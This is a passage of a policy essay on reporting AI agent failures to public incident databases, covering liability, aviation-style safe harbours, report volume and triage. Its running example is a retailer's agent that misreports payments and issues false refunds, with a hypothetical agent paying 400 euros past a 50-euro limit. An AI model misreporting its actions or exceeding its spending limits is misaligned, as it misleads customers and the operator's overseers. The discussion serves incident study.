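The false refunds would almost certainly not match any row. Nobody died, the losses were small, and the agent misreported a payment without evading any control. An agent that paid out 400 euros when its limit was 50 would be closer to a control incident, since the US agencies list unauthorized financial transactions as an example of one.

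Even incident reports that the law requires may never reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports required by the EU go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. An operator that wants other companies to learn from its failure will usually have to publish an account of it voluntarily.

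### Objections to sharing findings

A company may fear that an entry will reveal its customers' data, its business methods or a weakness that others can exploit. A fictional trace protects the customers but not necessarily the company. If a certain phrase makes a retailer's agent pay refunds to people who are not entitled to them, the retailer should fix the fault before publishing the phrase. It can tell the agent's supplier immediately, since other retailers may be at risk. Contracts should require retailers and suppliers to warn each other of such faults. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for stronger clauses on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

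Liability is harder to deal with. An honest entry about false refunds is also written evidence that the retailer's agent misled customers, and a lawyer could quote it in court. Agarwal and Nene observe that companies receive no reward for reporting voluntarily. The companies with the best logs might therefore have the most to lose, because they would find and report more failures than competitors that don't look for them.

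Aviation reduces this problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish mistakes. NASA removes names from crews' reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI could protect companies that promptly report and repair a failure, but it would have to leave customers free to claim compensation, so that the retailer would still owe the missing refunds after reporting the failure.

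The people who run the databases may have a different objection, which is that they would receive too many reports. The AI Incident Database has received 5,866 submissions since it began. If 1,000 operators each sent it 30 findings a year, it would receive more than five times that number every year. Many would be harmless oddities or duplicates, and the editors would have less time for serious cases. Companies raised similar objections in cybersecurity, where a 2022 US law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours. They objected to the scope and cost of the proposed rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing the rule on 11 November.

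Leaving out small failures also has a drawback. Sidhu and colleagues describe the argument that harms can look trivial one at a time but be severe in total. A loss of 40 euros is trivial, but if the same agent worked for 1,000 shops as large as the retailer, customers would be missing 2 million euros a month.

Operators can do most of the sorting before an editor sees a submission. They can submit only confirmed failures with an identified harm or near harm, combine all cases of one failure in a single entry, and run a program that checks the database for matches before they submit. If the program finds a close match, the operator can propose its case as a variant of the existing entry and add its prevalence figure there. Operators can send weaker signals to the agent's supplier or to a group of companies that use the same product, which can check their own logs for the same pattern. The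 supplier could then submit one entry for all the affected shops, with the number of sessions and false refunds at each.
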